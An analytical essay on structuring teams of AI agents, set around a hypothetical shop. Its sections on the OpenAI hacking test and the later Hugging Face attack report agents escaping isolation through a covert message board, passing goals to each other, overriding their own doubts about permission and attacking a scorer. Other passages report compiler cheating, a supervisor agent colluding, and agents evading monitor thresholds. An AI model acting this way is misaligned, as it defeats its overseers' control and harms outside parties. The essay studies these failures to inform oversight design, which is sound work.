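Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, describes a project that worked without an orchestrator. Over two weeks, 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code in the language C into instructions a processor can run. The project cost just under $20,000. The compiler has about 100,000 lines, can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and passes 99% of the tests in most of the collections Carlini tried.

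Each agent chose its own task, usually the most obvious next problem, and claimed it by creating a small file with the task's name. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system Git made the second choose another. This also used locks, but each task had its own, whereas Cursor's 20 agents queued for a single shared file. That probably explains part of the difference between the two projects. The shop's warehouse ledger has a similar advantage, because a program keeps the count and agents don't have to remember to release a lock.

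The team had no orchestrator, but Carlini still gave it direction. He gave some agents standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or improving speed, and spent most of his effort on tests and other feedback for the agents. He found that the tests had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem.

The agents got stuck when they tried to compile the Linux kernel. It was one huge task, so all 16 ran into the same error, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the fault was in that selection, so different agents could look for different faults. A human thus divided the work, as a planner would at Cursor.

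The code the compiler produces runs slowly, and adding new features often broke old ones. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, an expert on compilers, reviewed the compiler's code and was generally impressed.

### Why the rankings differ

Task structure explains the most about how well teams did. They did well when the work split into parts that agents could finish separately, such as questions about a merger or hundreds of failing tests. They did badly when each step depended on the one before, as in PlanCraft. The compiler project is the clearest example because the agents, the model and the way of claiming tasks stayed the same. The team made progress on separate tests, stalled on Linux, and made progress again once a new test split the problem. The shop's refund enquiries resemble the separate tests. The furniture decision is more like PlanCraft, because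 nobody should order before someone has checked the space.

Stronger models seem to need less structure, but they also gain less from working in a team. In the scaling study, the small model GPT-5 nano repaired 5% of the software faults by itself and 35% in a central or peer-to-peer team. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 70% by itself but only 50% in a central team and 55% with peers. Each figure is rough because it comes from 20 tasks. These results are compatible with Dochkina's finding that Claude benefits from choosing its own role, since that finding concerns how much freedom to give team members rather than whether to form a team.

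Automatic tests can do part of an orchestrator's job. An agent that can run a reliable test doesn't need a superior to tell it that its code is wrong, and a list of failing tests shows it what to do next. Willison describes existing test suites as a "cheat code" for building a browser. The shop can test whether an order exceeds the warehouse's free space, but it has no comparable test for whether a reply will satisfy an angry customer. Peers could manage with little supervision when checking orders against free space, but would need more when replying to angry customers.

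How much agents can see of each other's current work also matters. In the scaling study, the agents that saw none of it had the lowest average success rate. In Dochkina's pilot, the agents that saw only a history of earlier tasks scored lowest. Debating peers could see each other's work and did about as well as a central team. For the shop, this suggests giving all ten peers current figures on space, money and vans before paying for an agent above them.

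### Success without safety

These studies measure how well agents complete tasks, not how safely they do so. Dochkina's overall index gives compliance failures and errors a 15% weight, but the paper doesn't report that component separately for each procedure. None of the studies counts how often agents exceeded their authority or did something that couldn't be undone.

An arrangement that is good for output may be bad for safety. When Cursor required every change to be free of errors, work slowed drastically, and many agents worked on the same faults. It therefore accepted a small, steady rate of errors and suggested a final clean-up before release. That is sensible for code that nobody uses yet. The shop could treat draft product descriptions the same way, but not payments, because a later clean-up can't recall money that has already been sent.

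Some of the agents also broke the rules while making progress. The compiler was supposed to be complete, but it calls GCC for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, which Carlini describes as cheating. Cursor's agents used outside libraries in a browser they were meant to build from scratch, although Lin blames this on instructions that didn't clearly rule it out. One of Carlini's agents accidentally shut down the program that kept it running.

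A benchmark that counts only finished tasks would not measure most of this. If the shop used one, a team that completed 63% of its orders but paid several suppliers twice would rank above a team that completed 60% and paid every supplier once.

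## When supervisors share the faults of the agents they watch

A supplier that sends the same invoice under two different numbers may well be paid twice. The buying agent sees two invoices and pays both. Its supervisor runs on the same language model, reads the same two documents and approves both payments, and so does the head of purchasing, a third copy of the model. The three checks in the log are worth only one, because all three copies made the same mistake. The large benefit of extra reviewers in the earlier calculations depended on their mistakes being independent, and language models' mistakes often aren't.

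### What independence means

Two supervisors are *independent* with respect to some kind of fault if knowing that one missed a fault doesn't make it any more likely that the other missed it too. For supervisors A and B,

P(B misses | A misses) = P(B misses).

Two supervisors, A and B, are independent if B's miss rate on the faults that A missed is the same as its miss rate on all faults. If they are independent and each misses 10% of double payments, B should still catch 90% of the ones A missed. Similarly, a supervisor is independent of its agent if it misjudges the cases the agent got wrong no more often than those it got right. Perfect independence is rare because some inputs, such as a smudged invoice, are hard for anyone to read.

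A supervisor can lose its independence from the agent it watches in three ways. The two may have the same *blind spots*, and so make the same mistake without ever having communicated. One may *influence* the other through conversation, as when a supervisor that would have spotted a double payment reads the buying agent's explanation first and finds it convincing. Or they may have a *common interest*, so that the supervisor notices the double payment but doesn't report it because doing so would hurt them both.

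These faults all appear in the log as approvals, but they need different remedies. Replacing the supervisor's model may remove a blind spot, but if the owners judge the new supervisor by the same sales figures as the agents it watches, it has as much incentive to leave problems unreported as the old one did.

### Three reviewers with half their misses in common

In the earlier example, three independent reviewers who each miss 100 of 1,000 bad orders together let through only one. Now suppose half of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause, such as an invoice layout that the model they all use misreads. All three miss those 50 orders. Each also misses 50 of the remaining 950, or about 5.3%, and these misses are independent. The chance that all three miss any given one of the 950 is 0.053³, so on average they let through about 0.14 more. In total, about 50 bad orders (5%) get through, 50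 times as many as with independent reviewers.

The table gives the share of bad orders that every reviewer misses, if each misses 10%.

| Reviewers | No shared cause | A tenth of misses shared | Half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

In the last column, the third reviewer stops only two or three more bad orders in 1,000, and no number of reviewers can bring the share below 5%. This limits what the shop can gain by adding layers or adding reviewers to one layer.

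A second reviewer's independence can therefore matter more than its skill. If the owners add a reviewer that misses 10% of bad orders but shares half its misses with the first, 5.3% of bad orders get through. A fully independent reviewer that misses 50% would let through slightly fewer, 5% (10% × 50%).

The owners could plant 1,000 known faults to estimate how often two reviewers miss the same ones. If each reviewer misses 100, both should miss about 10 of the same faults if their misses are independent, or about 53 if half of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause. But a person inventing faults for the test will probably choose ones that look wrong to a person. The agents' own mistakes looked right to the model that made them, so a supervisor running on the same model may miss more of those than the test suggests.

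### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured the overlap using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong. (The lead author, Elliot Kim, is a different Kim from the ones behind the medical reviewers and the 260 configurations.)

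When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had nine wrong options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. One pair of models on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

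These percentages don't translate directly into the table above. If a shared cause always produced identical answers and all other joint errors were random guesses, about 40% of the joint errors on Helm and 34% of those on Hugging Face would have a shared cause. But those figures are shares of the errors both models made, while the table uses a share of all the errors each model made, including those the other avoided.

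The results show that using models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. On the Hugging Face data, models from the same company agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often, and sharing an architecture was associated with a further 7.6 points. On Helm, the difference for models from the same company was only 2.2 points. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after controlling for company, architecture and size where the data included them.

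Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants, and each interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been independent. Some of that agreement is legitimate, since an applicant who can't do the job should fail everywhere, but the rankings were still far from independent.

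When a model judges another model's answers without an answer key, it tends to accept the errors it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. A supervisor weaker than its agents might therefore stop good orders as well as approve bad ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Raw agreement is a poor measure of resemblance, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. They therefore used

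(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. The result is 0 for independent models and rises towards 1 as their mistakes become more alike.

Nine models judged the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. But the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. The bias was strongest in the smaller judges.

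Like the first study, this one found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and their mistakes overlap more if the trend has continued. Both studies used questions with definite answers and models that had no contact with each other, so they measure blind spots, not the effects of models talking to each other or having a stake in the outcome.

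### A manager for a shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom where a supervisor and the agent it oversaw ran on the same model and talked to each other. The agent, a Claude agent called Claudius, first ran the shop alone and lost money, partly because it gave discounts to colleagues who pressed for them. In the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put another Claude agent, Seymour Cash, in charge as chief executive. Cash set targets and ruled on requests for lenient treatment of customers, and Claudius reported to it through a chat channel.

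After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. Cash refused more than 100 requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale, so counting only discounts would overstate its success.

Staff sometimes came in to find that the two agents had chatted all night, ending in exchanges about "eternal transcendence". When an engineer proposed a contract fixing the January price of a large amount of onions, both agents were ready to sign until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The onion contract looks like a shared blind spot, and the all-night chats look like mutual influence. The approvals could have either cause, or could come from a shared eagerness to please customers, which Anthropic suspects both agents got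 from training.

The shop started to make money, but Anthropic suggests that this may have been in spite of Cash. Claudius had also received newer models, better instructions and new tools, and colleagues were tiring of asking for deals, so nobody can isolate the manager's effect. Anthropic thinks it helped more to require Claudius to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. A separate agent for custom T-shirts and other merchandise also did well, which Anthropic attributes partly to its clearly separate job. Neither change required a second copy of Claude to have better judgement than the first.

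### Links that no supervisor set up

Anthropic had created the channel through which Cash and Claudius talked. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI created one for themselves.

In an OpenAI test of its models' hacking skills, tens of thousands of agents were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared internal service and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do. About 700 of the agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face's systems, mainly to try to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

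These agents soon had something like an orchestrator, although no supervisor had put them in touch. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this agent. The agents also developed words for claiming a job or telling others to wait, but they still interfered with each other's work.

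The agents also took goals from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that doubted whether it had permission to go further, paused, and continued after another agent told it to. Some agents refused to take part, but over 90% of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same internal research model, so they probably shared weaknesses before they communicated. OpenAI believes the habit of seeking contact came from training in which agents were supposed to work together.

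The shop has 450,000 pairs of task agents that share no supervisor. If a buying agent and a van-booking agent began to leave each other notes in the comments field of a stock record, their supervisors might see only ordinary work. If 50 agents in five branches report that a supplier is reliable, the owners could also mistake this for independent confirmation, when the agents may be repeating one agent's opinion.

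Someone has to monitor the links between agents as well as each agent. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier signs. An internal team had noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July didn't know this. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, although already knowing what happened gives a company an advantage in such a check.

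### When silence pays

A supervisor and its agent may both see a fault and agree to hide it. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) works out when they benefit from doing so, using an early version of a model he published in 1986. In the model, a principal owns the business, an agent does the work but would prefer to put in less effort, and a supervisor produces nothing but can observe something about the agent's effort and report it.

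In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts and an engineer inspects a sample of them. The owner can see that parts have arrived but can't yet tell whether they are good. If no payments are secret, the owner can pay the engineer a fixed wage. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, and the owner can base the worker's pay on the engineer's reports.

This fails if the worker and the engineer can secretly exchange favours. Suppose the owner deducts £10 from the worker's pay for each fault the engineer reports, and the engineer finds five. If the engineer reports none, the worker saves £50 and can do the engineer a £20 favour in return, so both gain at the owner's expense.

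The owner could pay the engineer a bonus for each fault reported. If the bonus is below £10, the engineer and the worker still jointly gain by hiding faults. At exactly £10, they gain nothing by hiding them, but faults no longer cost them anything either, because the engineer receives whatever the worker loses and can hand it back. Above £10, they would profit from making faulty parts on purpose. Tirole shows that in this extreme case the supervisor is useless to the owner at any wage.

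Supervision becomes useful again if the owner later learns about quality from another source, such as customers' complaints. The owner can then make the engineer's pay depend on those complaints, which gives the engineer a reason to be strict. If the outcome is a sum of money and the supervisor doesn't mind risk, the supervisor can bear the whole gain or loss, so that secret deals cost the owner nothing. Tirole notes, however, that most supervisors do mind risk.

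He also expects most secret favours to take forms other than money. As evidence that supervisors protect the people they watch, he cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of two French state organizations, where foremen usually sided with their workers and getting information out of them was hard.

A supervisor can also do an agent a favour by not checking its work. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends the model to let the agent pay the supervisor to stop monitoring. It shows that the principal can ignore such deals if monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. A supervisor that never checks files no false report, so the shop's owners would have to log which records each supervisor opened as well as what it concluded.

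The head of purchasing earns no wages and doesn't dislike work, so the model applies only loosely. But the owners can accidentally give supervisors and the agents they watch a common interest. If they rate the whole purchasing branch by completed orders, its supervisors and buying agents all score better when nobody reports a double payment. Rating the supervisors by the faults that turn up later, in returned goods or suppliers' accounts, would be closer to Tirole's solution. Peers can also collude. Purchasing can bargain with delivery by openly offering to pay for space under rules the owners have accepted, but the two are colluding if they agree to overlook each other's faults.

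Some agents may help their peers without needing a favour in return. In July, agents at OpenAI offered their skills in exchange for help, but METR also found that many joined in because they were generally inclined to help their peers, and that some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. Changing how the owners rate agents might do little to prevent this.

Secret deals are also a problem when control isn't delegated. *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives* (Mookherjee, 2006), a survey of the later theory, reports that collusion among subordinates typically widens the range of cases in which delegation can do as well as any other arrangement.

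### Remedies and their costs

*Different models* may share fewer blind spots, but the evidence on correlated errors suggests that using a model from another company removes a fairly small part of the overlap. The owners also have to test and maintain two models. To keep the bargaining between peers even, the shop could use one model for all ten heads and another for the supervisors that check the branches' work.

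A simple program differs from a language model far more than another language model does. A program that checks for two payments of the same amount to one supplier within a month will miss almost every other fault and flag some legitimate repeat orders. But it is unlikely to misread the invoice in the same way as the buying agent, and no explanation from the agent can change its result.

*Separate information* reduces the buying agent's influence on its supervisor. The supervisor could read the invoices and write down its verdict before it sees the agent's reasons. This takes longer and produces more false alarms, because some odd payments have a good explanation. It also seems to conflict with earlier results, since peers need figures from each other to avoid overfilling a warehouse, and discussion slightly improved the medical reviewers' score. Supervisors can judge independently and still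 benefit from each other's information if they share figures freely but hold back their verdicts until each has committed to one.

*Rotation* mainly addresses common interest. Tirole argues that long relationships help people keep secret deals, which may be why organizations use outside consultants and move civil servants from post to post. He also expects organizations to rely more on impersonal rules, because they leave a supervisor less to offer in such deals. Rules also helped Anthropic's shop, but by keeping its agents from repeating known mistakes.

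A firm that rotates people loses what they knew about their branch. Programs are easy to rotate, but replacing one copy of a model with another leaves every blind spot in place. A program's memory can also survive in shared records. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service that held the agents' messages. The rebuild happened to erase the messages, but agents had a new message board by 8 July. The agent that started the new board later passed its work to a successor with a larger budget.

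An outside audit can in principle help with all three problems, but it is expensive and can lose its independence. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in free computing credits. A full inquiry of the kind METR recommends could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

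The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they left much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was one of the two models involved in the incident, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. METR reports that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. Another agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the summary might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the action. METR found no sign that its analysis agents lied, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed.

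The terms of access also limited the investigation. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, notes in a summary with the same title as the report that the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its planned fixes. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader objected that a company shouldn't get credit for an independent inquiry under such restrictive terms, and asked for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have.

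METR took no payment, but it depends on good relations with the companies it examines. It says it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redactions. It still stands by its conclusions. In Tirole's terms, future access is a favour that the company can grant or withhold. If the shop's owners hired an auditor, they could reduce this problem by letting the auditor choose which orders to examine and giving the heads of the ten branches no say in whether it is hired again.

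## The arguments for distributed control and for central governance

The auditor that the ten heads can't dismiss, the limit on total stock in the warehouse, and the credits that branches spend in an auction are all small pieces of central governance. The owners added each for a practical reason, and they may wonder whether to go further and put one agent in charge, or whether they have already gone too far. There are serious arguments for both views, but they conflict less than they seem to, because the arguments for distributed control are mostly about who makes the daily decisions and those for central governance are mostly about who makes and enforces the rules.

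### The case for distributed control

The argument for leaving decisions to the branches has four premises:

1. The knowledge that good decisions require is local.
2. Bounded authority contains errors.
3. Without a centre, no single failure or takeover affects everything.
4. Peers can settle whatever crosses their borders.

If all four are true, a central controller would have too little information and would put the whole shop at risk, and the peers could work without it.

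### Knowledge that is hard to pass on

The premise about knowledge comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argues that a central planner can't run an economy well because much of the relevant knowledge concerns particular times and places, and only the people there have it. Someone at a port may know, for instance, which ship is about to leave half empty. Statistics leave out such details, which may be out of date before they reach a planner anyway. Prices let people benefit from this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less, without having to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it.

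In the shop, a van-booking agent may learn that a courier has room for a few extra parcels this afternoon. The agent can book the space immediately, whereas a central controller would have to find that report among thousands of similar ones.

But software may not have the limits of Hayek's planner. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) points out that AI agents can exchange information much faster than people can, and that one coordinating agent could in principle deal with every other agent directly. A central program could read the notes of all 1,000 task agents.

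Reading everything solves only part of the problem. Some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts. For example, nobody knows how far a supplier will lower its price until a buying agent negotiates. Branches may also misreport what they know, as when the delivery branch doesn't report its spare space. Reading also costs money. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, and that firms will therefore use many cheaper, specialized ones.

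A reader of Drexler's post on the open agency model pointed out that picking one plan out of four billion supplies only 32 bits of information, because four billion is about 2³², while the plan itself may contain thousands of bytes. By the same calculation, a central controller that picks one of ten plans supplies just over three bits, and nearly everything in the plan comes from whoever wrote it. The reader suggested comparing two plans at a time and revising after each comparison, which would yield about two billion bits from the same number of plans. The controller could therefore contribute much more through many small corrections than through one big choice, but the corrections would take far more time.

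Hayek's argument is a case for prices, so it applies only partly to the branches, which have no prices between them unless the owners create credits. Each branch is also a small planned economy, with 111 members. The argument does support leaving haggling and van booking to the agents on the spot, but it gives little reason to keep the branches' figures on stock and money separate, because a program can easily collect those.

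### Limits, and the pressure to raise them

Drexler relies on bounded authority for safety. He argues that an open-ended goal may give an agent a reason to gather power in secret, while a bounded task comes with a limited time and budget. Similarly, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends several agents with narrow, clearly defined rules instead of one "all-powerful" agent for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant.

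However, branches that each stay within their own limits can still cause harm together, as two did when they overfilled the small warehouse. Similarly, if each branch is allowed to send a customer one message a day, the customer could get ten. The owners can add a joint limit, such as two messages a day from the whole shop, but then someone has to set that limit and keep count for all the branches.

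One reader of Drexler's post doubted that limits would stay fixed. Even if every part of an open agency were mostly well behaved, the reader wrote, there would be "immense optimization pressure for getting a larger budget". The reply was that there is also strong pressure towards honesty, since every deception leaves a record and people stop using a model once they catch it lying. The reader answered that the worry was about the system as a whole, not any single agent.

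That answer seems right. Suppose the returns department truthfully reports every month that it could answer customers faster with a 5% larger budget, and the owners agree each time. After a year its budget has grown by 80%, although nobody has lied or broken a limit. Another comment compared open agencies to misaligned corporations made up of good people, and added that corporations' goals can be very hard to change.

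The same comment pointed out that a designer can also give a single powerful agent a time limit and a budget. This weakens the premise as an argument for distribution, because a central controller could also work within limits and grant limited permissions.

The owners could make every increase expire after three months and renew it only if returns justified it. But somebody outside the branches would still have to compare their requests. A commenter also asked how an open agency would decide which of a company's projects deserve money, and using bounded tasks is not enough to settle that.

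### Many small failures or one large one

If one agent runs the shop and has a 1% chance of failing badly in any month, the shop has a 1% chance of losing everything that month. If ten heads each run one branch, a tenth of the shop, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 9.6%. But each failure affects only one branch, and all ten will practically never fail together. The average loss is the same in both cases. Distribution protects against a total loss, which is most valuable to owners who couldn't recover from one. It also limits a fraudster who gains control of one head to that head's branch.

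In theory, centralization also makes the quality of management vary more over time. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) find this in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, using a model of how those in charge appoint new managers. A very capable person at the top greatly improves the choice of managers, and presumably a poor one makes it correspondingly worse.

The protection shrinks if the heads share a model. If half of each head's failures come from a fault common to all ten, all ten heads fail together in about one month in 200, half as often as a single agent would fail. The July attack on Hugging Face, in which most of the agents ran on the same model, suggests this is a practical concern. Limits in code still hold when every head makes the same mistake. If no branch can spend more than £10,000 a day, a mistake that all ten heads make costs at most £100,000 a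 day.

### Too slow to matter?

Critics of peer arrangements often say that bargaining takes too long. One of Drexler's readers thought an open agency would be too slow to defeat a hostile AI, and perhaps too slow or too expensive for ordinary work. Another replied that software can evaluate the plans, so the agency could run in real time on perhaps 10 to 20 times as much hardware. The extra hardware would be worth its cost where the user of an AI is held responsible for the damage it does. The first reader, who had assumed that people would have to approve each decision, then dropped the objection.

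This reply weakens part of the case for the open agency, because when people review fewer decisions, supervision depends more on evaluators that may share the planners' blind spots.

In the shop, two supervisors can exchange offers within seconds, and a default rule applies if they run out of time. Bargaining is too slow mainly in emergencies. If the shop's patio heaters turn out to be a fire risk, all ten branches should stop selling and shipping them immediately. They can negotiate later over who bears the loss, though customers who already have a heater at home will not be part of that negotiation.

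### The case for central governance

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. Some harms fall on people outside every negotiation.
2. Someone must be able to stop the whole system.
3. Common rules need one interpreter.
4. Responsibility needs an address.

If these claims are true, the shop needs some common institutions even if all ten peers are competent and get on well. It doesn't follow that the shop needs an agent to tell purchasing and delivery what to do each day.

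### Neighbours and other outsiders

The purchasing and delivery agents might agree to schedule lorries for four in the morning, when the roads are empty. Both would benefit, but the lorries would wake the neighbours. Economists call such harm to outsiders an *externality*.

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to pay for the externalities they cause. In one example, many agents search a shared database. An agent that adds text that is 95% redundant pays a high fee because it makes everyone's searches less accurate and more expensive, while one that adds new, verifiable information pays a low fee. They also consider a tiny tax on every interaction between agents to discourage them from flooding each other with requests.

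Whoever sets the fee has to estimate the harm, and a central body may not understand what it governs well enough to do that. Tomašev and colleagues concede that redundancy is sometimes useful and that each kind of problem would need its own way of valuing information. Hayek's objection applies here too, but it is weaker against rules than against plans. For example, the owners can forbid deliveries before seven in the morning without knowing what the lorries carry.

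The economist Ronald Coase raised a different objection in 1960, that outsiders can bargain too if it is clear who has which rights and bargaining costs little. A single neighbour might accept £20 for each early lorry. With 300 households, however, negotiating could cost more than the early deliveries are worth, and any household could hold out for a higher price. Other outsiders, such as someone who will buy a faulty heater next year, can't bargain because they don't know they are at risk.

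### A switch for the whole shop

*Circuit breakers* are automatic rules that slow or halt activity when a measurement, such as the number of transactions per minute, passes a threshold. Tomašev and colleagues propose several levels, from higher charges or rate limits for a few very active agents to a pause on all non-essential activity. Normal operation resumes only after someone identifies the problem and, if necessary, contains it.

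Stopping an agent properly also means stopping any work it has delegated. If the owners halt the agent that sells the dangerous heaters but not the van-booking agent it has already instructed, the heaters still ship. Someone must therefore be able to follow delegated work from one branch into another.

But a switch that stops everything is also a single point of failure and a concentration of power. Tomašev and colleagues warn that whoever captured the central components could disable the safeguards or, at worst, use them as weapons. An attacker who held the shop's switch could threaten to close it on the busiest day of the year. Separating the power to stop from the power to direct helps, because whoever holds the switch then can't place orders or move money. The owners could also require a second person's consent to keep the shop closed for more than an hour. The paper offers no full solution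 and leaves open how to keep those who govern "accountable and incorruptible".

Agents may also learn to stay just below the thresholds, for instance by spreading a burst of transactions over a longer time. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the triggers to be secret and to change. This makes evasion harder, but a branch then can't tell whether a halt followed the rules, so an outside auditor should be able to see the triggers.

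### One meaning for each rule

Suppose a common rule promises customers a refund if their goods arrive late. Returns counts the days from the order and delivery counts them from dispatch, so two customers who waited equally long may get different answers. In a similar example from IMDA, a customer support agent offers refunds to resolve complaints quickly, and a revenue protection agent blocks those above a certain amount.

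A single interpreter could decide what "late" means, but it might become a bottleneck. If one in 1,000 of the shop's actions raised a question about a rule, the interpreter would get 60 questions an hour. But if it published its answers and 95% of questions repeated earlier ones, it would have to answer only three an hour.

If every branch must read a rule the same way, the owners also can't learn which of two readings works better. They could let branches differ where the difference harms nobody, such as in how politely an agent must phrase a refusal, and require a single reading where money or safety is at stake.

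### Where responsibility goes

When many agents contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible, which Tomašev and colleagues call the "problem of many hands". They point to corporate law as a model, since it holds the firm liable as a single entity. If one company owns the shop, customers already have someone to sue. This premise therefore supports having an identifiable owner, but not a central controller.

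An agent that handles complaints about all ten branches could gradually turn into a central controller, because having to answer for everything they do gives it good reason to demand a say in all of it. The owners can resist this by making each head answer for its own branch and the centre only for the common functions.

That leaves harms that no single branch caused. Tomašev and colleagues suggest insurance for these, with premiums that depend on an agent's role and tasks. An insurer can pay the victim before anyone has established fault, and it can refuse to cover an agent whose controls are too weak. But it has to understand the risk well enough to price it, which is difficult for a system this new.

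### One approval or two

The two arguments conflict most directly over approvals. Supporters of distributed control want a branch to be able to go ahead by itself, while supporters of central governance want someone else to review the decision first. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985; published in a journal in 1986) shows that either side can be right.

They compare two arrangements for selecting projects. In a *polyarchy*, two units decide independently, and a project that one rejects goes to the other, so one approval is enough. In a *hierarchy*, a lower unit passes the projects it approves to a higher unit, and a project needs both approvals. Every unit makes mistakes. If each approves a certain project with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, the project's chance of acceptance is

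*p*(2 − *p*) in a polyarchy and *p*² in a hierarchy.

The polyarchy's chance of accepting a project is higher by 2*p*(1 − *p*), the probability that the two units disagree. It therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

Suppose the shop's agents propose 1,000 orders, of which 800 are good and 200 are bad. A reviewer approves 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, and each good order earns £100. The table shows the results, before the cost of reviewing, for two possible losses per bad order. The last row adds a committee, a third form that *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) compares with the other two.

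| Approvals required | Good orders accepted | Bad orders accepted | Profit if a bad order loses £100 | Profit if a bad order loses £500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer's | 720 | 40 | £68,000 | £52,000 |
| Either of two (polyarchy) | 792 | 72 | £72,000 | £43,200 |
| Both of two (hierarchy) | 648 | 8 | £64,000 | £60,800 |
| Two of three (committee) | 778 | 21 | £75,680 | £67,360 |

The polyarchy and the hierarchy treat an order differently only when the two reviewers disagree, which happens with 144 good orders and 64 bad ones. The polyarchy accepts all of these orders and the hierarchy refuses them. Accepting them earns £14,400 from the good orders and costs 64 times the loss from a bad one, so the two arrangements break even when that loss is £225. The polyarchy is better when the loss is smaller, because refusing the good orders then costs more than approving the bad ones, and the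 hierarchy is better when the loss is larger.

The number of reviews also differs. The polyarchy needs a second review only for the 240 orders that the first reviewer rejects, for a total of 1,240 reviews. The hierarchy needs one for the 760 that the first reviewer approves, for a total of 1,760. The committee does best in both columns but takes 2,208 reviews, even if it calls the third reviewer only when the first two disagree. More reviewers can reduce both kinds of mistake further, but Sah (1991) points out that a completely reliable system of unreliable parts would need infinitely many parts. If all the reviewers were copies of one model that always agreed, every row of the table would match the first.

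The comparison can also change when reviewers adapt to the arrangement. In a second version of the model, each unit chooses how good a project has to look before approving it. Units in a polyarchy set a stricter standard because nobody will check their approvals and because some of the projects they see are another unit's rejects. With equal gains and losses and a simple pattern of errors, the polyarchy then earns more when fewer than half of the projects are good, whereas with fixed standards a poorer set of projects favoured the hierarchy. The owners would have to measure how their reviewers behave under each rule, because figures from one arrangement may not apply to the other.

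In this model, a hierarchy's decisions don't depend on rank. Sah and Stiglitz show that a polyarchy in which any unit can veto a project accepts the same projects as a hierarchy in which every unit has to approve. Purchasing and delivery could therefore be as cautious as a hierarchy, without a superior, by giving each other a veto over large orders. They would have to tell each other about every veto, whereas units that can each go ahead alone don't need to communicate.

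### Ostrom's many centres

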